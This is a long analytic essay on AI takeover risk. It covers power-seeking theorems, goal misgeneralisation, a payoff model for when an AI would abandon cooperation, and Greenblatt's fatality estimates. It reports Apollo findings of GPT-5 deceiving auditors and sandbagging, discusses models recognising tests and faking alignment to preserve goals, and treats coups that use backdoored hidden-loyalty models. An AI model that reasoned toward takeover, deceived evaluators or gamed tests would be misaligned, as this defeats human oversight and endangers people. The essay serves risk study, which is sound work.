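The proof pairs each reward function that favours switching off with one that favours staying on. It does this by swapping the rewards for "off" and A, which gives A the highest reward. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour staying on as favour switching off. This is true whatever the four rewards are, and extra states such as B and C can only add to the majority.

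Turner and colleagues also define the *power* that an agent has in a state *s*:

power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*(*s*) is the total reward the agent would collect from *s* onwards if it acted perfectly, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the agent can no longer affect. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values reward one step later compared with reward now. The average is over many reward functions, and the fraction in front turns a total into a reward per step. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. Being on has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three.

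The same pattern holds in larger environments. In Pac-Man, death leads to a single "game over" screen, while survival leaves thousands of possibilities open. Avoiding the ghosts is therefore best under most reward functions, even though most of these functions are nothing like the game's real scoring.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that an AI would take resources from people, and they acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others. Their theorem also concerns perfect agents, and no trained AI is perfect. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended it to many imperfect agents, roughly those that somebody could redirect from one outcome to another by changing a setting. Turner nevertheless came to think that he had been wrong to study perfect agents at all,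 because perfect behaviour in the real world would be impossibly complex and may reveal little about what a trained network does.

### Are random goals a good guide?

The theorem counts reward functions, but developers do not choose them at random. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorems describe what AI systems would do if nobody tried to give them good goals, while we want to know what they will do when people try. Turner and colleagues accept that developers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

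Thorstad explains the problem with counting by imagining that he meets an old lady in the street. He could help her across, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping her is best in only 6 of the 24 ways to rearrange these numbers, but he wasn't just lucky to turn out law-abiding, because his upbringing made some arrangements far more likely than others. Training may do the same for an AI.

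He also imagines that designers replace the off switch with a "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has nine states, and A, B and C lie outside it, the best of the twelve states is in Dreamland for three-quarters of reward functions. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would go there and stay. Either they would, and designers could easily remove the danger by adding a Dreamland, or they would not, because an intelligent agent would see that the nine states are much alike, and counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour.

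Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's goals are random, and finds that much less follows from this than Bostrom thought. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are chosen at random, so that no possible world is more likely to please her than any other. In a single decision between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if the choice is between exterminating humanity and gardening.

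He does find three biases. Sia leans towards acts with more predictable results, towards keeping her present desires, and, when she faces a series of decisions, towards acts that leave her more choices later. He illustrates the last with a game in which Sia can either take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and she is equally likely to prefer any of them, she has only a one-in-ten chance of taking the first.

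Gallow doubts that these biases make Sia dangerous. People might react unpredictably to an attempt to exterminate them, and a world without them might offer her fewer choices. A bias towards further choices is also not a bias towards survival. Sia would probably play Russian roulette if refusing ended the game and each round she survived brought another decision. Gallow also stresses that "more likely" does not mean "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

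His calculation assumes that we can't infer how much Sia likes one world from how much she likes another. Most recognisable goals produce more orderly preferences. For example, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible prefers every world with a billion paperclips to every world with a thousand, so controlling factories helps it in a great many situations.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to both critics and defends part of the thesis. He defines power by the range of outcomes an agent can bring about and the probabilities it can give them. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

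Real choices are seldom so clear, because nearly every act closes off some possibilities while opening others. Which of two positions gives an agent more power often depends on what the agent wants, and Tarsney concludes that the thesis may predict little in such cases. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, because absolute power includes everything that any lesser position offers, whatever the agent's goals.

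We may therefore learn little from the thesis about an ordinary AI assistant, but a good deal about an AI that could become a singleton. The thesis still does not imply that such an AI would harm people to become one. An AI that cared about people might want absolute power to protect them, or refuse it for their sake.

### Why might training leave the wrong goals?

Developers adjust a model until its behaviour scores well. Different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but lead to different behaviour in a new situation, a failure that researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. Thorstad describes an experiment by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent came to value keys for their own sake, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. In another experiment, an agent learned to harvest trees where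 they were abundant, then chopped just as fast in new surroundings and destroyed the forest. A separate problem is that developers can reward the wrong thing to begin with.

Thorstad accepts that such errors will happen but doubts that they will be large enough to cause a catastrophe. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. The argument works only if the AI gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or values something else so highly that it outweighs any harm to people. The agents in these experiments were very simple, and Thorstad thinks a model that has learned from text on nearly every subject is much less likely to confuse keys with chests. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence seeking the fastest cure for cancer, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. He thinks many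 arguments for catastrophe involve a "wise fool", an AI clever enough to overpower humanity but unable to see or respond to the reasons against doing so.

But a conversation mainly tests what a model knows, and the danger depends on what guides its actions. The essay *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes between being able to explain an act's consequences and being influenced by them, and cites recent incidents as some evidence that a model can do the first without the second. For example, a model may know in the abstract how people would respond to a security incident but give this little weight after a long effort to get past an obstacle. So GPT-4o's good answer is some evidence that large models will avoid absurd goals, but weaker evidence about how a model would act in the middle of a difficult task.

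### When would an AI stop cooperating?

A misaligned AI might behave well for as long as it needed people or feared them. Suppose that it values continued cooperation at *c*, a successful takeover at *w* and a failed takeover at *l*, and that an attempt would fail with probability *p*. It would do better to attempt a takeover if

(1 − *p*) × *w* + *p* × *l* > *c*.

Suppose success is worth 0.9 to the AI, cooperation 0.6 and failure 0. The AI should make the attempt if its chance of failure is below one in three. If people already give it nearly everything it wants, so that cooperation is worth 0.89, it should make the attempt only if that chance is below about 1 per cent. A generous bargain can therefore give an AI that might lose a reason not to try. As the AI gets stronger, its chance of failure falls, and once it is certain to win, any gain over cooperation is enough to justify the attempt.

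Tarsney proves a similar result for agents with random goals. Almost any such agent would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain power that extends its abilities in every direction.

The best objection is that *w* depends on how much the AI cares about the people it would defeat. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with countries. A state that seeks power will not necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the welfare of people elsewhere. Even an AI with imperfect values might regard the harm to people as worse than everything it stood to gain. In that case *w* would be lower than *c*, and the AI would keep cooperating even when it was sure to win.

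The AI's values would have to be good enough, though, and a modest concern for people might not outweigh the use it could make of the whole world's resources. The comparison with countries is reassuring partly because countries have had rivals who could retaliate, so it tells us less about how a state would behave if it had nothing to fear.

### Is there only one chance to get it right?

Engineers learn from failures. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue, and manufacturers used the finding to build safer aircraft. The crashes killed dozens of people but left others able to do this work. If a dominant AI turned out to have bad goals and refused correction, people might be unable to apply what they learned. Yudkowsky has long argued that humanity must therefore align the first sufficiently dangerous AI on the first try.

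An AI's good behaviour before it becomes dominant is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Suppose an aligned AI passes every test, and a misaligned AI has a 1 per cent chance of failing each one. If an AI passes 500 independent tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall by a factor of about 150, because a misaligned AI would have only a 0.66 per cent chance of passing them all. But if a misaligned AI can tell a test from a real opportunity and behaves well in every test, both kinds of AI will pass all 500, and the odds will not change.

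The AI might sincerely try to serve people while it was weak, then behave differently once it had absolute power, because nothing in its training had resembled that situation. This would be goal misgeneralisation rather than deception, as with the agent that encountered more keys than it had seen in training.

The usual reply is that developers will build a series of weaker systems before they build a dominant AI. They can test alignment on each one, find failures while they do little harm, and correct them. This has worked on a small scale. Researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. They largely fixed this by moving the coin in about two per cent of the training levels.

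Improvements may also last from one generation of AI to the next. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for present models will strongly influence more powerful ones. That would be good if present models behave well, but flaws could persist in the same way.

The strength of this reply depends partly on the pace of progress. During an eightfold rise in capability, developers have a year to study the systems that appear if capability doubles every four months, but only three months if it doubles every month. MIRI recalls that AI went from never having won a match against any professional Go player to never losing one against the best in about a year. A similar jump in more dangerous skills would leave little time to study systems strong enough to be informative but still weak enough to stop.

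Even in a slow rise, the weaker systems would differ from the dominant one in an important way, because none of them could have taken over. Developers can stage a fake opportunity to take over, but a capable AI may recognise it as fake. Giving an AI real but limited power provides better evidence of how it would behave. An AI that runs a bank's payments has real chances to abuse its position, but the bank can still replace it.

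Developers might also get more than one try if a dominant AI kept accepting correction. They would need to instil that willingness before the AI became dominant, and could fix its other values later. That seems easier than getting everything right at once, but nobody could be certain the AI would accept correction until it was able to refuse.

### What do current models show?

Recent models sometimes behave as the argument predicts, on a small scale. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, a set of safety tests by Apollo Research from 2025, found that GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors false information, broke explicit promises, and performed badly on purpose to avoid losing abilities that would serve a long-term goal. It did so less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Performing badly on purpose for a later goal is the kind of instrumental reasoning Bostrom described. But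 Apollo Research also found that the goals in the model's instructions significantly influenced its deception. The tests are therefore better evidence of how GPT-5 would pursue a goal it was given than of whether it had dangerous goals of its own.

Test results are harder to interpret when models reason about the tests. OpenAI observed that, by the end of one stage of training, models in some scenarios reasoned so elaborately about their situation that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in a test or in training. A model can also correctly recognise a test of alignment, in which it should refuse a dangerous instruction, but wrongly conclude that the testers reward obedience. A model's conduct in a test may therefore partly reflect its beliefs about what the testers want, even if it has no hostile plan.

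According to *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, there is also evidence that models sometimes adjust what they do now because of how it will affect their successors, which they in some cases describe as future versions of themselves.

Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and a model that thinks about later versions of itself could attempt it. For example, a model that values honesty might expect training to change it if it gives an unwelcome answer. It might then give the answer its trainers expect, instead of the one it believes, so that later versions stay honest.

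A model with bad goals could protect them in the same way. But a model that considers its successors is not necessarily hostile to people or trying to preserve anything.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Models have improved considerably since then, so the judgement about capabilities is now less reassuring. No model has yet had a real opportunity to take over the world, and the evidence about what one would do with that opportunity remains indirect.

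## Would a dominant AI kill everyone on purpose, and could it?

If a misaligned AI ruled the world, people would have permanently lost control of their future, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Whether the AI would also kill them depends on what it wants and how much it would have to give up to spare them. Some researchers think it would almost certainly kill everyone, while others expect most people to survive without any power.

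As Sienicki and Sienicki stress, the AI would not have to hate anyone. A builder who drains a marsh has nothing against the frogs.

### Three reasons to kill

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives three reasons why people might die if misaligned AIs took over. Killing people might help the AIs gain or keep power, the AIs' industry might make Earth uninhabitable, or the AIs might want people dead or changed.

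Killing people who might resist is deliberate, because their deaths are a means to the AI's security. Nate Soares of MIRI adds, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival to the first. He thinks destroying humanity would be easier for the AI than watching everybody and stopping every attempt.

A commenter on his essay replied that several superintelligent guards for each person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive. Fear of resistance is in any case a stronger motive for an AI whose position is still insecure, and an AI that had to exterminate people to be safe from them would not quite be a singleton yet.

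If a dominant AI's industry killed people, their deaths would be a foreseen side effect. An AI that wanted as much computing power as possible might cover the land with machines, use the oceans as coolant, and collect sunlight before it reached Earth. It would know that people could not survive this, but their deaths would not help it achieve its goal.

An AI might also want people dead or changed as an end in itself. Models learn from a vast amount of material about people, so faulty training might give one a goal that concerns people but that nobody intended. For instance, an AI that wanted human approval might rewire everyone's brain to approve of it. Greenblatt counts such rewiring as death if it turns someone into a very different person without their informed consent. He thinks such goals are unlikely, because an AI that reflected on them would probably come to want something less specific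 than putting existing humans in a particular state.

### What would it cost to spare people?

People need only a very small share of the resources available to an AI that controls the whole solar system. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light (*To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Eight billion human bodies, at 100 watts each, run on 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

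Keeping people alive would probably lose the AI more resources through delay than through the energy it takes. An AI that wants as many galaxies as possible would lose some by starting late, because the expansion of the universe keeps putting distant ones out of reach. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive, if necessary in shelters, would probably slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. He puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually use. Preserving Earth as well would take more, but probably still less than a billionth.

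The AI would still need a reason to leave Earth its sunlight, even though it would lose very little by doing so. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), compares Earth's share of sunlight to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, an amount he would never miss but would not necessarily give away.

People might be able to trade with an AI for the sunlight they need, but the AI could also simply take what they have. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but that gain is measured against leaving each other alone. Yudkowsky points out that European settlers could gain more by taking Native American land than by trading with the people who lived on it. Human work might also become worth less than it takes to keep people alive, as happened to many horses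 when cars replaced them and their work was worth less than their feed.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It models a misaligned, greedy AI that is stronger than people and must choose between trading with them and robbing them. If it takes everything, people flee and its future income falls, so it does better to take only part of what they make. People can also threaten to produce no more than they need to survive. Robbery then yields nothing, and a patient AI will pay in advance for goods it would otherwise steal.

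These protections fail against a singleton. People cannot flee an AI that rules everywhere, and in the model, the lack of an exit is one of the conditions under which humanity does badly. A strike is also useless against an AI whose machines do all the work it needs.

A dominant AI might need only a few gigawatts and leave the rest of the sunlight alone, but Yudkowsky doubts that developers would stop at such an AI. If one escaped into the woods with a single solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, its makers would call it a failure and build another. They also earn more from AI that persists with hard problems. His example of this persistence is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. During a hacking test, the program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start, so o1 found a way to start it and made it print the answer.

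The episode shows persistence at a task somebody had set, which is very different from wanting unlimited energy. Commercial pressure would also end once a dominant AI could stop people from building its successor. If the first singleton happened to want little, nothing would force it to want more.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt has tried to estimate how likely these outcomes are, in what he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power, so his figures don't estimate the chance of such a takeover. He defines extinction as the takeover causing the death of every human within 300 years.

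He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AI will have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. It might care about them a little, or others might offer it something in return for sparing them. These others might be aliens it meets later who would like humans to survive. They might also be beings it can never communicate with, in which case the exchange would be *acausal trade*, where each party does what the other would want because it predicts that the other will do the same.

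A slight motive would not be enough about one time in five. An impatient AI might find even a month's delay too expensive. Several AIs in an industrial race might each refuse to slow down for fear of falling behind. Or the AI might never get round to it, as people and organisations often neglect cheap things that they mildly want. However, Greenblatt also sees perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the AI cares a good deal more about people, and this lowers the failure rate from 20 to about 15 per cent. The chance that a motive exists and is enough is therefore

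0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72.

He adds a little for AIs that do not want to expand quickly, which leaves about a 25 per cent chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. He then adds the other two causes.

| Cause of extinction | Probability, given a takeover | What the deaths are to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A foreseen side effect |
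| A wish for people to be dead or changed | 4% | Mostly an end |
| The takeover and the effort to keep power | 5% | Mostly a means |

These add up to 24 per cent, and Greenblatt's total is about 25. The true sum should be slightly lower, since humanity can go extinct only once. If the three risks were independent, the total would be between 22 and 23 per cent, but the inputs are too rough for this to matter. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average. Expected deaths are then

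25% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%,

or roughly 4 billion of the people alive today. If these figures are right, an AI that exterminated humanity would more probably have done it as a side effect than on purpose, by 15 to 9.

The estimate includes takeovers that leave several AIs in power, so parts of it would not apply to a singleton. A singleton has no race to win, which removes one of the three reasons why a slight motive to spare people might fail. Greenblatt also expects more killing when the AIs are weaker, because they would be less sure of winning without it. A secure singleton should therefore be less lethal than an AI still fighting for its position, although many people may die before it is secure.

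Most of the result depends on the first figure, the 85 per cent.

| Chance that the AI has a slight motive to spare people | Chance that this is enough | Chance that the motive saves people from industrial expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 72% |
| 50% | 85% | 43% |
| 15% | 85% | 13% |

One reader of the notes accepted the form of the argument but could not put the chance of slight concern above 10 to 15 per cent. He reasoned that if developers had made an AI care about people in the right way, it would probably not have taken over. He also doubted that many aliens would care whether humans in particular survived. Nobody knows whether aliens exist or has any evidence about what they would want, so the part of the 85 per cent that depends on trade with them is very weakly supported.

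### How likely is slight concern?

Soares wrote his essay about an AI that is completely indifferent to people, and Greenblatt agrees that such an AI would kill everyone if it had full power. They disagree about how likely such indifference is. Soares thinks making a superintelligence care about people even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputes this in a reply to the essay. He argues that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than that to preserve the environment, respect gods they are fairly sure do not exist, or even treat fictional characters well. Minds with messy preferences, he says, have many ways to care slightly about the civilisation that created them. He could accept a 50 per cent chance that an AI would care, but not one as low as 10 per cent.

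He puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions nearer to 50 per cent than to 99. He thinks the most likely cause is a conflict between powerful AIs. An AI at war might seize what people need to live because a few days' delay could decide the war, even though such a delay would hardly matter to a civilisation with billions of years ahead of it. Weak AIs might also kill many people while taking over, and some AIs might have preferences that human survival would frustrate. He thinks each of these scenarios is more likely than one in which an AI doesn't care about people at all and kills them for their resources.

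Christiano and Soares disagree partly because Soares thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage, so he does not expect long fights over resources. If he is right, Christiano's main reason for expecting mass death largely disappears, and people's survival depends mostly on whether that AI is indifferent to them.

Today's models learn from human writing, which is full of concern for people. Total indifference to people is therefore less plausible in them than in a machine with a single goal, such as making paperclips. But this is weak evidence about a superintelligence that has had time to reconsider its values, and even lasting concern would protect people only if it took the right form.

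### Would slight concern keep people alive?

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most of the ways an AI could care a little about people would not give people good lives. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of the parasites that eat other animals alive, if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise edit people to suit its other preferences.

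Even an AI that wanted people to get what they want could go wrong. It might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might govern people forever by the values of the 2020s, when its training began, even if they came to regret it. Or it might decide that all animals count almost equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and expect that the AI would not care about people.

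Caring about humans may be easier than some writers make it sound, because leaving people alone doesn't require a complete theory of what is good for them. A participant in the discussion of Soares's essay suggests that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. This value would give the AI a reason not to destroy existing humans, though not a reason to create humans if there were none. We don't know whether an AI that can redesign itself would keep this value.

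Whether an AI would spare people also depends on how its concern for them scales with what it could gain. It might be willing to devote a certain share of its resources to people, however much it had, in which case a billionth would be enough to keep them alive. Or it might place a fixed value on human survival and sacrifice it for anything worth more.

A reader's comment on Greenblatt's notes gives numbers for the second kind of AI. Suppose that it gains 1,000 points for every star it can use and loses one point for every person it kills. Killing all eight billion people would then lose it as many points as giving up 8 million stars. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay about humanity's likely fate under AI, about 4 billion galaxies are within reach. A billionth of them is four galaxies, or at least several hundred billion stars. If sparing people really meant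 giving up that many stars, this AI would kill them. It would spare them only if doing so took tens of thousands of times fewer stars.

Greenblatt means the first kind of AI, one that will give up a tiny share of its resources to spare humans. People often behave this way. Few of us would approve of killing a weaker civilisation to gain one more galaxy, even if we wanted the galaxy. An AI that judged only the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour whoever was there first.

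*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* nevertheless treats survival without power as the likely outcome. It compares people's prospects under AI with those of animals under people. People mostly endanger species that take a lot of resources to preserve, and farm animals suffer because people profit from them. A mature superintelligence would have no use for people and would need few resources to look after them, so even slight goodwill could be enough to give them a comfortable life. The essay places the main risk of extinction earlier, while AIs do not yet have an overwhelming advantage.

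A critic of the essay calls this balance fragile. If the AI valued people slightly less than other uses of the same resources, they would die out, and if it valued them slightly more, it would share some power with them. The range of concern that would leave people comfortable but powerless might therefore be narrow. But if keeping people comfortable takes a billionth of the AI's resources and sharing real power with them takes a tenth, the top of that range is a hundred million times the bottom.

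### Half of humanity, or all of it?

An average death toll of 50 per cent could mean that every takeover kills half of humanity, or that half of all takeovers kill everyone and the others kill no one. Greenblatt's estimate lies between these extremes, since about half of the deaths he expects occur in cases where some people survive. Some critics instead expect most takeovers to cause either few deaths or extinction.

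One argument that an AI would kill everyone on purpose is that people would fight back if its activities were heating the oceans. Either they would win before the AI became dominant, or it would have a new reason to destroy them. An AI that cared enough about people to avoid exterminating them, but not enough to avoid killing billions by accident, would need rather unusual preferences.

Another argument is that hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low while they work, but deaths can rise very quickly once they fail. Overwhelmed hospitals lose patients they could normally save, and massacres often follow the defeat of the army that protected the victims. If an AI broke through all these defences at once, little would stop it from killing everyone.

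Both arguments are plausible, but neither rules out an intermediate death toll. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, and the survivors rebuilt. An AI, unlike a disease, might deliberately kill the survivors. The case for clustering is stronger for a secure singleton, because people can no longer resist it and it decides almost entirely how many of them live. But it could still choose to keep a fraction of humanity, as people keep some horses.

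Greenblatt thinks the death toll from an AI takeover should affect our plans very little, since a takeover would disempower humanity anyway. Soares also cares mainly about the lost future. A critic commenting on his essay objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The critic argued that it is therefore misleading to tell them everyone will almost certainly die if the speaker mainly means that humanity will lose its future in space. Soares replied that he does expect deaths, and that he does not think a copy of somebody's brain in an alien zoo is much of an exception.

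### Could AI kill everyone?

An AI that wanted to exterminate humanity might be unable to. *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* cites a participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise, who said that the difficulty of killing nearly everyone was perhaps the most common argument made there against extinction by AI.

In May 2025, RAND published a study of whether AI could overcome this difficulty. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, summarises it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. To test this, they examined how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change. They did not ask whether an AI would try to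 kill everyone, and did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

The team judged that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but that disease or deliberate changes to the climate could plausibly cause extinction, though with immense difficulty. Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need four things to carry one out:

- an objective of causing extinction;
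- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing until it succeeded;
- the ability to keep going without people, because it would have to pursue the survivors after society had begun to collapse.

The attempt would fail if any of these were missing. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, but he opposes halting AI development because people value its benefits.

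The hypothesis sets a high bar, because a scenario can be likely enough to worry about without being conclusive. The study's failure to find a conclusive one is therefore only mildly reassuring. Current systems still seem to be some way from meeting the conditions. Axios's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) says AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

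### Why an AI in control would need no weapon

Critics of the RAND study object that conquerors seldom take over a country by killing everyone in it. In May 1940, German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and killed roughly a thousand people, in a country of about 9 million, and the Dutch army surrendered within hours. An AI could likewise win control with limited force, or with persuasion and money. It could then take as long as it liked to decide what to do with people and carry it out.

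The critics also doubt that anyone can list a superintelligence's options in advance, so conclusions about three threats are weak evidence about any other. The three don't include the growth of the AI's own industry, which Greenblatt considers the main route to extinction.

RAND asked whether an AI could exterminate people who are still free to notice, resist, hide and rebuild, whereas its critics ask what could happen once people have lost that freedom. Three of RAND's four conditions look very different for a dominant AI.

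| What RAND thinks an AI would need | An AI that does not yet rule | A dominant AI |
|---|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | Needed for the scenarios RAND examined | Not needed if its industry makes Earth uninhabitable |
| Control of physical systems | Has to gain it against opposition | Already has it |
| Human helpers and secrecy | Needs both until it has succeeded | Needs neither once its machines can do the work, since nobody can stop it |
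| The ability to keep going without people | Needed | Still needed |

The last condition gives people some protection. If an AI depends on human miners, engineers and power-station staff, it cannot kill them all without destroying itself. It would have a reason to keep people alive, though not to keep them free, until machines could replace them. After that, it could almost certainly cause human extinction.

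RAND's point about survivors is also much weaker under a singleton. Vermeer notes that even a small surviving population could eventually revive the species. That is true if the disaster ends, but a dominant AI could keep the survivors from rebuilding, or continue to use up the land and energy they depended on.

Even a small yearly risk becomes serious over enough time. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a dominant AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of no longer sparing people, because its goals drift or it finds a better use for Earth. The chance of extinction would be about 26 per cent (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) over the 300 years that Greenblatt considers, and about 63 per cent over 1,000 years.

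The yearly risk need not stay constant, however. An AI that valued people slightly might protect them for as long as it lasted, provided its goals didn't change. It would have a reason to keep them from changing, since it would be less likely to achieve its current goals if it stopped pursuing them. The same stability would make it impossible to change the mind of an AI that had decided against people.

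## What could people do with a dominant AI that obeys them?

A dominant AI that reliably did what its owner wanted would not turn on its owner, but it would leave everyone else at the owner's mercy. The owner could govern without anyone's consent, perhaps for ever, and could order the AI to kill people whom no army would agree to kill.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. They add that states putting power first will probably gain influence at the expense of those that don't, and that this could lead to catastrophe even if the AI is aligned.

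### Why rulers have always needed other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fire on crowds, officials to collect taxes and workers to keep the economy running, and all of them can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In March 1945, Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own factories, bridges and power supplies. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, persuaded many officials and officers to ignore the order, and much of what Hitler wanted destroyed survived.

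In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe how dictators depend on their supporters, who can abandon or overthrow them if dissatisfied. But a dictator with an automated army and police force, designed to follow orders with total loyalty, could suppress an uprising without asking people to take part.

Suppose an order needs the cooperation of 100 people, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. If an AI can carry out the order by itself, the order no longer depends on anyone's conscience except that of the person who gives it.

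Soldiers and officials obey partly because others do, and rulers promote the obedient. According to *The totalitarian threat*, a book chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan, brutal governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century and found plenty of people to help. So the need for human cooperation has often failed to prevent mass murder, though it has limited what rulers could do to their own supporters.

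Caplan also argues that these governments needed only a small part of their brutality to stay in power, and used it mainly to turn ordinary people, with their selfish concerns, into willing servants. A ruler with obedient machines would already have willing servants, so he might terrorise people less. But he would also have less reason to keep them fed, because he would no longer need their work or taxes.

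### How could a small group seize power?

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people might use AI to take over a country and identifies three risk factors.

A president might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that follow his personal orders, and could present each replacement as a way to save money. He could do this openly if he kept enough support until he had replaced the people who could refuse his orders.

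An AI could also have a hidden loyalty. Someone at an AI company might train a model to serve its customers faithfully until a certain person orders it to do otherwise. If the army then bought the model, that person would have a secret agent in every unit that used it. Ordinary tests might not reveal the loyalty, because the model would behave well until that person gave the order. If the model also helped to build later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Without such a model, a conspirator would have to recruit thousands of officers, any of whom might reveal the plot.

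The third factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A group that had them to itself could plan a coup, break into computers and design weapons with help its opponents could not match. Exclusive access could also make the other two factors worse, since outsiders cannot inspect a model they don't know exists.

Besides making AI obey the law, Cotra would require companies to have internal controls against secretly training a model to do something else, and a third party to check them. Keeping several companies equally capable would be another protection, but she points out that it would make an AI takeover harder to prevent, because a closer race leaves each company less time to work on alignment.

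People who attempt a coup with AI might also lose power to the AI. A commenter on the coup report argues that they would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use humans to control it. If the AI were secretly misaligned, they would have helped it remove everyone who might have stopped it. If it handed power back to them as ordered, that would at least suggest their alignment methods worked.

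Democracies face these risks too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government and finds that the features that help authoritarian rule occur in more than one kind of regime. These features include excessive reliance on automation, centralised collections of personal data and gaps in oversight, and they do not require advanced or even accurate AI. An elected leader who wanted to become a dictator might find many of the necessary systems already in use. But present systems still need many people to operate them, so they are more likely to strengthen a national tyranny than to produce a singleton.

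### Which tyrannies are existential catastrophes?

Concentrated power is not by itself an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki say that anyone who predicts such a catastrophe must explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. People who rule through a dominant AI could set up a temporary or lasting tyranny, or deliberately exterminate people.

A tyranny would be an existential catastrophe if it never ended and drastically limited what humanity could become. One that killed tens of millions of people and lasted for two centuries would not be, like Bostrom's ten-year Reich, if it ended and the survivors could recover. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts an "enforced" unrecoverable dystopia, imposed by a few on everybody else, among the existential risks.

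Even if an everlasting ruler were kind and people lived long, pleasant lives under him, they would still be permanently disempowered. How much of humanity's potential they would have lost depends partly on how much self-government matters in itself.

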